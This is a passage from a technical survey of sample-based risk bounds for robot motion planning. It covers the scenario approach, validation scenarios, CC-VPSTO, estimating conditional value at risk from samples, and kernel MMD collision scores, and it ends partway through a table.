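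The hard part is finding the support scenarios. In a convex problem they are always among the *active* ones, which the plan only just avoids. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) warns that in a non-convex problem a scenario can affect the plan without being active. Suppose a pedestrian in one scenario blocks the left side, so the planner goes right, where nobody comes near. That scenario is not active, but without it the planner would have gone left. The general method removes the scenarios one at a time and solves the problem again after each removal, so 1,000 scenarios require about 1,000 further optimisations.

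De Groot and colleagues avoid this problem with a planner called Safe Horizon MPC. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller repeatedly plans ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The planner uses its previous plan to replace each sampled pedestrian position with a straight boundary that the robot must not cross. Most boundaries lie behind others, so the planner can drop them. In one example, 10,816 scenarios left an average of 11 boundaries at each time step. The solver then solves a series of convex approximations and records every scenario that is active in any of them. This record always contains a support subsample. It may also include unnecessary scenarios, which make the risk estimate more cautious but never invalid.

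The planner has no time to draw more scenarios if the support turns out to be large, so De Groot and colleagues chose a support limit in advance, based on trial runs. With a limit of 10, a 5% risk limit and 99% confidence, the formula for r(s) requires 1,351 scenarios. A convex problem with ten variables would need about 370. The robot slows down if a plan exceeds the support limit, or if no plan keeps the full distance from every sampled pedestrian. The second case is always possible with a normal distribution, because a sample may land on top of the robot. The guarantee applies only when neither case occurs.

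In a simulation with eight pedestrians, the highest collision probability of any plan in 100 runs was 0.92%, measured on 100,000 fresh samples, against the permitted 5%. The support reached its limit in 2 of 33,564 planning cycles and never exceeded it. When the pedestrians could also turn and cross, the planner exceeded the support limit six times and failed to find a sufficiently safe plan 50 times, and the highest collision probability was 1.07%. The guarantee held, but the plans were overcautious, about five times safer than the engineer had asked for.

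Robots that solve similar problems repeatedly could reduce this excess. Berger and Jungers measure the true risk of earlier solutions and fit to it the distribution that a fully supported problem with θ variables would have. They then use the fitted θ in place of d to calculate how many scenarios the next cycle needs. They prove that the method finds the right number when the complexity of the problem is fixed. The method needs additional samples to measure the risk of each solution, and they have not yet analysed this requirement.

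### Fresh scenarios

The simplest way to remove selection bias is to choose the plan on one set of scenarios and test it on a separate set, the *validation scenarios*. The plan is then independent of the validation scenarios, so the binomial test applies as it does to any fixed plan, with the same corrected threshold. This works for any optimiser, number of variables and obstacle shape, and the engineer doesn't have to know how the search works. It also takes little computation, because the planner checks only the chosen plan on the new scenarios.

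The table compares the number of scenarios needed for a 5% risk limit and 95% confidence when the plan collides in none of them.

| Method | What must hold | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The plan is independent of the validation scenarios | 59, plus those used for planning |
| List of 100 plans | The list exists before the draw | 149 |
| Scenario approach, 5 variables | Convex problem, unique solution | 181 |
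| Support subsample of 5 scenarios | A way to find the subsample | 744 |
| Rademacher bound, one disc-shaped obstacle, one time step | Disc-shaped robot in the plane | about 33,000 |

If a plan fails the test, the planner can find another and test that one, but each attempt gives an unsafe plan another chance to pass. If a planner produces ten plans with a risk just above the limit and tests each at δ = 5%, the probability that at least one passes can reach 40%. Testing each at 0.5% keeps the total within 5% but raises the number of collision-free scenarios each plan needs from 59 to 104. Every attempt also needs new scenarios, since a planner that uses failures on a validation set to revise its plan is fitting the plan to that set. Brudermüller and colleagues advise limiting the number of attempts and switching to a fallback, such as a recovery controller, when no plan passes.

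*A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines the number of support scenarios and the result of a validation test into one risk bound. The bound suits a planner that has already computed both.

### CC-VPSTO: the corrected threshold inside the search

Brudermüller and colleagues also tried an approach that needs less computation, with a single set of scenarios and no validation. Their planner, CC-VPSTO, describes a path by a few via-points. A search algorithm proposes many sets of via-points, scores the resulting paths and moves its next proposals towards the better ones. The planner simulates every path in the same N scenarios. A path that collides more often than the corrected threshold allows receives a large penalty, which grows with each further collision to steer the search towards safer paths.

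The authors call this use of the threshold a heuristic because the chance that at least one unsafe plan passes is generally higher than the chance that a given unsafe plan passes. The search also favors unsafe plans that pass if they score well on its objective.

They prove a guarantee under the additional assumption that, for all but a share ε of possible scenarios, either every plan available to the search collides or none does. The chosen plan's risk is then at most α + ε with confidence 1 − δ. If the risk were higher, the scenarios in which every available plan collides would make up more than a share α of all scenarios. The number of these scenarios in the sample is binomial because it doesn't depend on which plan the search picks, and it can't exceed the chosen plan's own collision count.

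This guarantee is more useful when the search is narrow. If the car may choose any gap between 0.80 and 0.84 m, ε is 0.8 percentage points, which is small enough to be useful. For gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 m, ε is 15.7 points and the guaranteed limit on the risk is 20.7%, although even the smallest of these gaps has a risk of only 15.9%. Brudermüller and colleagues argue that a robot that replans several times a second changes its plan only slightly each time, so the relevant set of plans is small. They concede that this assumption may not hold at every step and is hard to verify. It is least plausible when the robot has to switch from one side of an obstacle to the other. The engineer could also force the new plan to stay near the old one.

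One experiment tested the heuristic on a round robot planning a path past one round obstacle whose position followed a normal distribution. It used ten risk limits from 5% to 80%, each with 100 and with 1,000 scenarios, and repeated each of the 20 settings 100,000 times. The risk of each path was then measured on 10,000 fresh scenarios. A run failed if the measured risk exceeded the limit, and the target was a failure rate of at most 5%.

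| Risk limit | N | Permitted violation fraction | Average measured risk | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 100 | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8.4% | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 100 | 13.0% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 17.8% | 17.9% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 100 | 51.0% | 52.8% | 7.5% |

The failure rate was above 5% in 17 of the 20 settings and reached 7.5% in the last row. With 100,000 runs, chance can move these rates by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the excess is real. It is also small, since at the 20% limit with 100 scenarios, 95% of the paths had a measured risk of 20.6% or less.

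The gap example is a benchmark because selection does no harm there. With 100 scenarios and one permitted collision, the smallest permitted gap has an average risk of 2.0% and a failure rate of 3.7%. CC-VPSTO does only slightly worse, at 2.2% and 5.0%. Its search probably had little more freedom than the choice of a gap, because with a single obstacle the main choice is how closely to pass. It did find two good paths, presumably one on each side, which would slightly raise the chance of choosing a path that happened to do well on the sampled scenarios. With many obstacles there would be more routes to choose from, as in the ten-route example.

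Some of the excess comes from measurement error. A risk of 5% measured on 10,000 scenarios has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, so a path whose true risk is just below the limit can measure above it. With 1,000 planning scenarios, this effect alone would raise the failure rate from 4.4%, the benchmark value for that sample size, to about 5%. With 100 planning scenarios, the paths' true risks vary much more, so measurement error has little effect.

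In a second experiment, the obstacle's position followed a distribution with three separate peaks. Brudermüller and colleagues raised N to 200, because a small sample can easily miss an isolated peak, and ran 1,000 trials at each risk limit. The failure rate was 2.6% at a 5% limit, 2.3% at 10% and 6.9% at 20%. The 6.9% rate exceeds the 5% target by more than chance would explain, since its standard error is 0.8 points. The benchmark value for that setting is 4.3%. The average measured risk still stayed below the limit in all three cases, and the average duration of the motion fell from 4.7 to 2.8 as the limit rose from 5% to 20%.

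The first row of the published table for this experiment gives 3.8%, 8.4% and 17.8% under a label that the text doesn't explain. These can't be 95th percentiles of the measured risk, because 6.9% of the paths exceeded 20% at the 20% limit, so the 95th percentile there is above 20%. They equal the permitted violation fractions for 1,000 scenarios in the first experiment. With 200 scenarios, the permitted fractions would be 2.0%, 6.0% and 15.0%.

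The average risk of 8.6% at the 10% limit also looks wrong. With 200 scenarios, the risks of individual paths should scatter by nearly two percentage points around their average, so an average of 8.6% would put roughly a quarter of the paths above 10%, but the reported share is 2.3%. An average of about 6.5%, the benchmark value, would fit that share, so 8.6% may be a misprint for 6.6%.

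## Estimating conditional value at risk from samples

The methods so far record only whether each scenario contains a collision. This keeps the statistics simple, but if a plan shifts by a centimetre and no scenario changes from safe to colliding, the violation fraction stays the same and an optimiser gets no information about whether the shift helped. Conditional value at risk changes smoothly with the plan because it also depends on how deep the collisions are and how close the near misses come.

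### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

In symbols, with Z for the constraint value and α for the tail share,

VaR = the smallest t for which P(Z > t) ≤ α.

In the running example, the VaR at 5% is 0.82 m − x for a gap of x. Requiring VaR ≤ 0 is equivalent to the chance constraint. The CVaR, the average over the worst 5%, is 1.03 m − x. Many finance and statistics papers label both measures by the confidence level, so their "CVaR at 95%" is the CVaR at 5% here.

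Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the result of a minimisation over an auxiliary level t:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / α }.

Raising t by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by P(Z > t)/α times as much. The two effects balance where P(Z > t) = α, so the t that minimises the sum is the VaR. The second term then adds the average excess over the VaR among the worst fraction α of outcomes. With this formula, a planner can optimise t along with its other variables, without sorting outcomes or locating a quantile.

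A CVaR of at most zero implies the chance constraint P(Z > 0) ≤ α. CVaR is the average of the worst α share of values of Z, so it can't be smaller than the smallest of them, which is the VaR. If CVaR ≤ 0, then VaR ≤ 0, and the constraint holds. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026) use this argument in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* to give a robot arm a probabilistic safety guarantee.

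The converse does not hold, and the CVaR constraint is more conservative. At 5%, it requires a gap of 1.03 m instead of 0.82 m, which lowers the true collision probability to 2.0%. How conservative it is depends on the shape of the tail. The same constraint would leave a collision probability of 2.5% if the worst 5% of encroachments were spread evenly over an interval, and 1.8% if the tail were exponential.

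### What happens when near misses count as zero

At a gap of 1.03 m, the worst 5% of scenarios are the 2% that collide and another 3% that clear the car by up to 21 cm. Their average clearance is zero if overlap with the car counts as negative clearance.

Scenarios without a collision have a residual of zero, so they don't offset the collisions. If the collision probability is at most α, the worst α share of scenarios contains every collision, and the CVaR of the residuals is the average residual over all scenarios divided by α. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) proves this identity for any loss that is non-zero only within the tail. The CVaR of the residuals is therefore zero only if the plan never collides, which no finite gap achieves under a normal distribution. A planner has to minimise this CVaR or allow it some positive value in metres, which does not correspond to a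 fixed collision probability. For example, a 5% CVaR of 7 cm could come from a 2% risk of collisions averaging 18 cm or a 5% risk of collisions averaging 7 cm.

A collision indicator, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, also loses the depth. Its CVaR is p/α if p is at most α, and 1 otherwise. This is a rescaled collision probability, so estimating it from samples is exactly as hard as estimating p. Any advantage of CVaR over a count of collisions therefore comes from the distances.

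### Averaging the worst αN samples

To estimate CVaR from N scenarios, the planner replaces the expectation in the minimisation formula with an average over samples. With 100 scenarios and α = 5%, the result is the average of the five largest constraint values. If αN is not a whole number, the smallest value included in the average gets a fractional weight. With 50 scenarios and α = 5%, the two largest values count fully, the third counts half, and the planner divides the sum by 2.5.

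Some planners, such as that of Enwerem and colleagues, instead round αN up and average that many of the worst samples. *RCSP* (2026), a planner for robots among moving obstacles, does the same apart from its convention for fractional tails. With 50 scenarios, rounding up means averaging the three worst, which gives the CVaR at 6%, a slightly less cautious figure.

The estimate is too low on average. For any t fixed in advance, the sampled expression is an unbiased estimate of the true one. But the estimator uses the t that minimizes the sampled expression, and the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages. This is the same selection bias as before, except that t is chosen instead of the plan. For large N, the bias is about (1 − α)/(2N·f), where f is the probability density of Z at the VaR. In the example, it is 2 cm for 100 scenarios and 2 mm for 1,000.

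The estimator is worse with small samples, and when αN ≤ 1 the estimated CVaR is just the largest sample. Lowering t below the largest sample by one centimetre reduces the first term by one centimetre and raises the second by 1/(αN) centimetres, which is at least as much, so the minimum lies at the largest sample. The constraint "CVaR ≤ 0" then means "no sampled collision" and no longer depends on α.

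For α = 5%, the CVaR estimate equals the largest sampled value with 20 scenarios or fewer, and for α = 1% with 100 or fewer. A planner that takes the smallest gap satisfying a 5% CVaR constraint on 20 scenarios therefore sets the gap to the largest sampled encroachment. That gap averages 0.93 m, and its true collision probability exceeds 5% in 36% of draws. So the margin between CVaR and VaR, which should have kept the plan well inside the limit, has largely disappeared.

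### The standard error, at equal α and at equal safety

Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, write the estimate as

estimate = VaR + (1/(αN)) · Σ max(Zᵢ − VaR, 0) + remainder,

where VaR is the true value. The remainder consists of products of two small errors, so for large N it is negligible beside the sum. What is left is an average of independent terms, whose variance is

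(1/(αN)) · [σ² + (1 − α)(CVaR − VaR)²],

where σ² is the variance of Z within its worst α share. The first term in the brackets reflects how much the depths in the tail vary, and the second reflects how many samples happen to land there. The factor in front is one over the number of samples in the tail, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the effective sample size. With 100 scenarios and α = 5%, it is five.

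In the example, σ is 19 cm and CVaR − VaR is 21 cm, so the CVaR estimate from 100 scenarios has a standard error of 12 cm. The standard error of the VaR estimate is √(α(1 − α)/N)/f, or 11 cm. At 5%, the VaR estimate is slightly more precise, but the CVaR constraint is stricter. A VaR constraint that requires the same 1.03 m gap has a tail share of 2.0% and a standard error of 15 cm, so it would need about 40% more scenarios to match the precision of the CVaR estimate.

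The advantage depends on the tail of the distribution. The table also shows the same calculation for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same standard deviation of 0.5 m but produces extreme values much more often.

| Distribution of the encroachment | Gap required by CVaR at 5% | Collision probability at that gap | Standard error, CVaR at 5% | Standard error, VaR at 5% | Standard error, VaR for the same gap |
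|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.03 m | 2.0% | 12 cm | 11 cm | 15 cm |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.12 m | 1.5% | 37 cm | 14 cm | 35 cm |

With the heavier tail, the CVaR estimate is noisier than that of an equally safe VaR, because a single extreme sample among the worst five can shift the average a lot. The VaR estimate depends only on the samples near one level, not on how far the others lie beyond it. If the chance of exceeding a distance d falls as d^−2.5, the standard error of CVaR is about 30% larger than that of VaR. If it falls as d^−2 or more slowly, the CVaR estimate has infinite variance, while the VaR estimate still has a finite standard error.

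These standard errors give the typical size of the error, but not how often a planner accepts an unsafe plan. In the normal example, the smallest gap that satisfies the 5% CVaR constraint on 100 scenarios averages 1.01 m, and its true risk exceeds 5% in roughly one draw in twenty. That compares well with the corrected count, but it assumes a normal distribution. Suppose instead that every collision is 1 cm deep and every safe scenario clears the car by 10 cm. With four collisions in 100 scenarios, the five worst values average −1.2 cm and the plan passes. A plan with a collision risk just above 5% then passes 44% of the time. The confidence level of a sampled CVaR constraint therefore depends on the distribution.

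### Finite-sample bounds

A bound that holds for every distribution needs some limit on how bad an outcome can be, because a sample can't rule out a rare and enormous loss. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, assumed that the loss lies in a range of width R. With confidence 1 − δ, the true CVaR then exceeds the estimate by at most

R · √(5 ln(3/δ) / (αN)).

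For residuals capped at 2 m, with N = 100 and α = δ = 5%, this margin is 4.0 m. The CVaR can't exceed 2 m, so the bound is uninformative. The margin first drops below 2 m at 410 scenarios. For comparison, the standard error for these residuals at a gap of 1.03 m is 7 cm.

Brown's second inequality limits how far the estimate can exceed the true value, but its margin grows like 1/α instead of 1/√α. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) reports that Wang and Gao improved the growth to 1/√α in 2010. For safety, underestimates matter more, since they can let a dangerous plan through.

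Brown's proof also requires a continuous distribution, which residuals don't have because most of them are exactly zero. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) proves a similar concentration result without this requirement. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (2019) also covers any distribution on a bounded range and gives explicit constants, with αN in the exponent for errors in both directions.

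In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) compute an upper bound from the sorted samples. They assume that the sample understates the chance of bad outcomes by Hoeffding's margin, and they place the missing probability at the cap. With 100 scenarios the margin is 12.2 percentage points, which exceeds the whole 5% tail, so the bound equals the cap of 2 m. The bound becomes informative only when the margin is smaller than α. That takes 600 scenarios for α = 5% and 14,979 for α = 1%, the same numbers that Hoeffding's inequality required for a count with no collisions. The engineer also has to know the cap. The original paper stated that the upper bound didn't depend on it, but Thomas (2020) corrected this in an erratum to say that the bound doesn't depend on the lower limit on the loss.

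Mhammedi and colleagues construct a variable whose average equals the CVaR, then apply inequalities for averages. Most of the resulting margin shrinks when the estimated CVaR is small, as it usually is for a plan that a planner has already made safe.

The next table shows the four bounds for residuals capped at 2 m, with α = 5% and 95% confidence. The last column assumes a gap of 1.03 m, where the true CVaR of the residuals is 7 cm.

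| Bound | Margin with 100 scenarios | Scenarios for a margin of 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 4.0 m | about 164,000 |
| *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* | 3.4 m | about 75,000 |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | reaches the cap | about 240,000 |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | 14 m | about 36,000 |

Thomas and Learned-Miller found their upper bound tighter than Brown's in most of their experiments, but they acknowledge that it can be looser. It is looser in this example because it moves probability to a cap of 2 m, while most collisions are a few centimetres deep.

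Better proofs could narrow these margins, but only up to a point. Suppose a plan has a 2.95% chance of a collision 2 m deep and is otherwise safe. Its 5% CVaR is 1.2 m, yet 5% of sets of 100 scenarios contain no collision. Any bound that holds for every distribution with 95% confidence must therefore be at least 1.2 m after 100 collision-free scenarios. An engineer can calculate this figure directly by multiplying the exact binomial limit of 2.95% by the cap divided by α.

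### Heavy tails, dependent samples and repeated CVaR

When the loss has no known maximum, bounding the error of the CVaR estimate requires an assumption about the loss's tail. Kolla and colleagues derived a bound for losses whose tails fall at least as fast as an exponential. It limits only how much the estimate can exceed the true CVaR, an error that is harmless for a safety constraint, and its constants depend on the unknown density near the VaR.

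In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) assume much less, requiring only that the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + λ is finite for some λ between 0 and 1. The error then shrinks like (1/α) · N^(−λ/(1 + λ)). With λ = 1/2, it shrinks like one over the cube root of N, so halving it takes eight times as many scenarios instead of four. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no estimator can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions.

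The factor is 1/α here and 1/√α in Brown's bound because the two bounds make different assumptions about the tail. Brown's bound assumes a cap on the outcomes, which also limits the variance of the worst ones. The bound here assumes only a finite second moment, which is an average over all outcomes. The worst 5% may account for all of that average, so their own second moment can be up to 20 times larger.

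Mulumudi and colleagues found that a single extreme observation can also make the planner choose the wrong option, even when another is clearly best, and that the probability of this falls only as a power of N. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) makes the estimate more stable by ignoring samples above a threshold. But in a collision constraint, those samples are the deepest collisions, so leaving them out lowers the estimated risk.

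Scenarios cut from one long traffic recording resemble their neighbours, so they carry less information than independent ones. Mulumudi and colleagues show that when dependence fades exponentially with time, N samples are about as informative as N/log N independent ones. *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (2026) allows dependence that fades more slowly and tolerates some corrupted stretches of data. Planners that simulate their own scenarios still use the older inequalities. For example, *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) builds on Brown's and on Thomas and Learned-Miller's. It adds a way to bound the CVaR under a slow simulator by sampling from a faster one, if the planner knows how much the two distributions can differ.

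All of these results concern one CVaR for a whole trajectory. Some planners instead apply CVaR to the remaining risk at every decision step, and each level can multiply the estimation error by 1/α. With α = 5%, three levels can multiply it by 8,000. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) points out that the resulting error bounds become useless for small α or long horizons. It applies CVaR only to the immediate cost of each step, which avoids this problem but doesn't bound the risk of the whole trajectory. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, show that the number of samples needed for repeated CVaR grows like 1/α², so lowering α from 5% to 1% takes 25 times as many samples.

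### A trajectory planner with a sampled CVaR constraint

Lew and colleagues put the CVaR constraint inside a trajectory optimiser. They model the vehicle with a differential equation that includes random disturbances and random parameters, such as an unknown payload mass. The planner minimises the expected cost while requiring that the vehicle reach its goal on average and that the CVaR of the constraint value for the whole trajectory be at most zero.

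The sampled version introduces one extra variable yᵢ per scenario and requires

αN·t + Σ yᵢ ≤ 0, yᵢ ≥ 0, and yᵢ ≥ (constraint value in scenario i, at each time step and for each obstacle) − t.

These conditions contain no maximum and no step function, so a standard gradient-based solver can handle them when the obstacle distances are smooth. Lew and colleagues solve the problem as a series of convex approximations. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to N. They estimate that a planner could replan 30 times a second with 30 scenarios if it started from its previous solution and solved one approximation per cycle.

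Their finite-sample lemma states that the true CVaR of the optimised plan is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

N ≥ (C + h·√(2 ln(1/δ)))² / ε².

Its proof shows that the average of t + max(Z − t, 0)/α over the sampled scenarios is within ε of its expectation for all plans and all t at once. The planner can therefore keep the true CVaR at or below zero by lowering the limit on the sampled CVaR from 0 to −ε.

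The lemma specifies the constants C and h only as finite and large enough. In the inequality behind it, C contains the product of 256, the size of the search space, the square root of the number of variables and the sensitivity of the sampled expression to the plan. That sensitivity grows like 1/α, so the required N grows like 1/α². For gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 m, t within half a metre of zero and α = 5%, C is about 10,000. Guaranteeing an error of 10 cm would then take about ten billion scenarios. Lew and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative and rely on experiments to show that small samples work.

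They planned with 50 scenarios, repeated each setting 30 times and tested every plan on 10,000 new scenarios. In one task, a drone carried an unknown payload past obstacles of uncertain shape, and in the other, a car met a pedestrian whose willingness to give way was random. The baseline assumes normal distributions and adds up the risks of individual time steps and obstacles. All figures are medians over the runs.

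| Task | α | αN | Violations, CVaR planner | CVaR on fresh scenarios | Cost, CVaR planner | Violations, baseline | Cost, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 5% | 2.5 | 2.1% | 0.01 | 76.6 | 1.3% | 69.9 |
| Drone | 10% | 5 | 5.6% | 0.04 | 54.0 | 2.3% | 61.8 |
| Drone | 20% | 10 | 8.4% | 0.02 | 48.3 | 3.9% | 54.5 |
| Drone | 30% | 15 | 11.7% | 0.00 | 46.0 | 6.0% | 50.7 |
| Car | 1% | 0.5 | 0.2% | −0.03 | 56.3 | 0.0% | 60.2 |
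| Car | 2% | 1 | 0.3% | −0.05 | 56.1 | 0.0% | 58.1 |
| Car | 5% | 2.5 | 0.8% | −0.05 | 53.5 | 0.3% | 55.0 |
| Car | 10% | 5 | 3.1% | −0.02 | 50.9 | 1.2% | 52.5 |

The median violation rate stayed below α in every setting, while a planner that ignored uncertainty violated the constraint in 73.8% of the drone scenarios and 53.1% of the driving ones. For the drone, the CVaR on fresh scenarios was positive at three of the four levels, so the median plan slightly violated the CVaR constraint, as expected from the estimate's downward bias. It still met the chance constraint because CVaR leaves a margin. The median doesn't show how many of the 30 runs exceeded α, so the experiment doesn't support a claim about confidence.

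Lew and colleagues call the baseline overly conservative, and at equal α it is safer and usually has a higher cost. In these data, the CVaR planner's sampled constraint brings the violation rate closer to the chosen α, but it doesn't lower the cost at similar violation rates. For the drone, the baseline at α = 10% had 2.3% violations at a cost of 61.8, while the CVaR planner at α = 5% had 2.1% at 76.6. For the car, both planners reached 0.3%, the baseline at a cost of 55.0 and the CVaR planner at 56.1.

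In a third task, a hopping robot had to jump as far as it could on ground with uncertain friction, and its jump was planned using 30 scenarios. As α rose from 5% to 50%, the slip rate on 100,000 fresh scenarios rose from 0.5% to 7.1% and the jump lengthened from 0.58 to 0.69. When the planner used only the average friction, the robot jumped 1.10 but slipped half the time.

With 50 scenarios, αN is 0.5 for the driving runs at α = 1% and 1 for those at α = 2%. In both cases the sampled constraint allows no sampled violations, so the two optimisation problems are identical. The small differences in the table, 0.2% against 0.3% violations and a cost of 56.3 against 56.1, can come only from the random draws and the solver. Even for a plan fixed in advance, 50 collision-free scenarios only support an upper limit of 5.8% on the collision risk at 95% confidence, so the choice of α doesn't explain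 the low measured rates. The rates are also low for a plan that only avoids 50 samples, which has a median risk of 1.4% in the gap example. Something else, perhaps the solver's approximations, probably kept the car further from the pedestrian than the sampled constraint required.

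## Using a kernel distance as the measure of collision risk

With 50 scenarios and α = 5%, a sampled CVaR depends on at most three residuals. Sharma and Singh propose a risk measure that uses all 50. A plan that never collides has a residual of zero in every scenario, so they score a plan by the distance between the distribution of its residuals and a *point mass* at zero, which puts all its probability there. They measure this distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares distributions using a kernel.

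### From kernels to a distance between distributions

A kernel k(a, b) scores how similar two numbers are. Sharma and Singh use the Laplace kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|/σ),

which equals 1 when the numbers coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *bandwidth* σ sets how fast it falls. With σ = 20 cm, two residuals 10 cm apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two residuals 1 m apart have a similarity of 0.007.

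A kernel must also be *positive definite*, meaning that the sum of cᵢcⱼk(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all pairs is never negative, for any numbers aᵢ and weights cᵢ. Each number a then corresponds to an arrow φ(a) in an abstract space, and k(a, b) is the inner product of φ(a) and φ(b). Under the Laplace kernel every arrow has length 1, so the tips of φ(a) and φ(b) lie √(2 − 2k(a, b)) apart. This distance approaches its upper limit of √2 as a and b become very different. The space usually has infinitely many dimensions, but every calculation reduces to kernel values, so no coordinates are needed.

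A distribution becomes the average of the arrows of its outcomes, its *mean embedding*. The MMD of two distributions is the distance between their mean embeddings. For independent draws X, X′ from one distribution and Y, Y′ from the other,

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)].

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, use this distance to test whether two sets of data, such as measurements from two laboratories, come from the same distribution. They define it as the largest difference between a function's means under the two distributions, among all functions of length at most 1 in the kernel's space, hence the name maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Under the Laplace and Gaussian kernels, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Under a quadratic polynomial kernel, it is also zero for different distributions with the same mean and variance.

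### From a desired distribution to a point mass at zero

The idea grew out of reactive collision avoidance, in which a robot chooses only its next command. The constraint comes from the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that lead to a collision if everyone holds their course and speed. Jyotish, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Reactive Navigation under Non-Parametric Uncertainty through Hilbert Space Embedding*, constructed a "desired distribution" of the constraint value that lay almost entirely on the safe side. The robot then preferred commands whose distribution of constraint values was close to the desired one in the kernel's space. This took up to eight times less computing time than fitting and comparing mixtures of normal distributions. However, the robot first had to find a version of the uncertainty under which an ordinary command would almost certainly be safe.

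*CCO-VOXEL* (2021), a planner that works with an uncertain map of the surroundings, replaced the constraint value with the residual. Every safe outcome then has a residual of zero, so the ideal distribution is always a point mass at zero and the planner does not have to construct it.

In *Leveraging Distributional Bias for Reactive Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty*, Gupta, Singh and Krishna (2022) brought this version back to reactive avoidance. Their robot draws 100 samples of its own state and 100 of the obstacle's, combines them into 10,000 pairs, scores 625 candidate commands and picks the one with the lowest score. They rejected the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions, because it needs a formula for both distributions. It would also be of little use against a point mass, because in one direction it is infinite whenever a collision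 is possible, and in the other it equals −ln(1 − p), which can't be computed without knowing the collision probability p.

Sharma and Singh apply the same score to whole trajectories, with the worst violation at any time step as the constraint value.

### The calculation for five residuals

For N residuals r₁, …, r_N with equal weights, the formula becomes

MMD² = (1/N²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) − (2/N) · Σᵢ k(rᵢ, 0) + 1.

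The final 1 is the similarity of zero to itself. (The last line of the derivation by Gupta and colleagues prints the middle term with a plus sign and without the factor 2, but their earlier expansion is correct.)

With σ = 0.20 m and five scenarios whose residuals are 0, 0, 0, 0.10 m and 0.30 m, the kernel values are k(0, 0.10) = 0.607, k(0, 0.30) = 0.223 and k(0.10, 0.30) = 0.368.

- The double sum has 25 terms. Nine pair a zero with a zero and two pair a collision with itself, which gives 11. Six pair a zero with 0.10 m and add 3.639, six pair a zero with 0.30 m and add 1.339, and two pair the collisions with each other and add 0.736. The total is 16.714, and dividing by 25 gives 0.669.
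- The similarities to zero add up to 3.830, and multiplying by 2/5 gives 1.532.
- MMD² is 0.669 − 1.532 + 1 = 0.137, and the MMD is 0.370.

### Collision probability times a distance

The arrow of a safe scenario is φ(0), which is also the mean embedding of the point mass. Only collisions pull the average away from it. If collisions have probability p and their depths have mean embedding μ, then the residuals have mean embedding (1 − p)φ(0) + pμ. Subtracting φ(0) leaves p(μ − φ(0)), so

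MMD = p · D,

where D is the kernel distance between the colliding residuals and zero. The same holds for a sample if p is replaced by the violation fraction. In the example, the two collisions have D = 0.924, and 0.4 × 0.924 = 0.370. A planner therefore needs kernel values only for the scenarios that collide.

If all collisions have the same depth v, D is the distance between two arrows, and

MMD = p · √(2(1 − e^(−v/σ))).

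If the depths follow an exponential distribution with mean m, D simplifies to √(m/(m + σ)). In the running example, collisions at a gap of 0.82 m are 21 cm deep on average. With σ = 20 cm, D is 0.74, and the MMD is 0.037 for a collision probability of 5%.

D depends on more than the depth of the collisions, because arrows that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Suppose 2 of 40 scenarios collide, each 30 cm deep. With σ = 20 cm, the MMD is 0.062. If one of the collisions were 1.30 m deep instead, the plan would be more dangerous and the CVaR at 5% would rise from 30 cm to 80 cm, but the MMD would fall to 0.057. With σ = 2 m, the same change raises the MMD from 0.026 to 0.032. So, depending on the bandwidth, the MMD can rate a plan as safer when one of its collisions is much deeper.

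Sharma and Singh write that as their measure approaches zero, so does the collision probability. That holds if the MMD is exactly zero, but a small MMD doesn't imply a small p. With σ = 20 cm, a plan that scrapes the obstacle by 1 mm in every scenario has an MMD of 0.10, the same as a plan with a 7% chance of a collision several metres deep. An engineer who needs a statement about p can enlarge the obstacle by a margin b when computing residuals, so that every real collision has a residual of at least b. Applying the definition by Gretton and colleagues to the function k(0, ·) then gives

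p ≤ MMD / (1 − e^(−b/σ)).

With b = σ = 20 cm, the collision probability is at most 1.6 times the MMD. However, near misses within 20 cm now also raise the score.

### What the bandwidth does

The table shows the MMD when 5% of scenarios collide, all to the same depth.

| Bandwidth σ | Depth 5 cm | Depth 20 cm | Depth 1 m |
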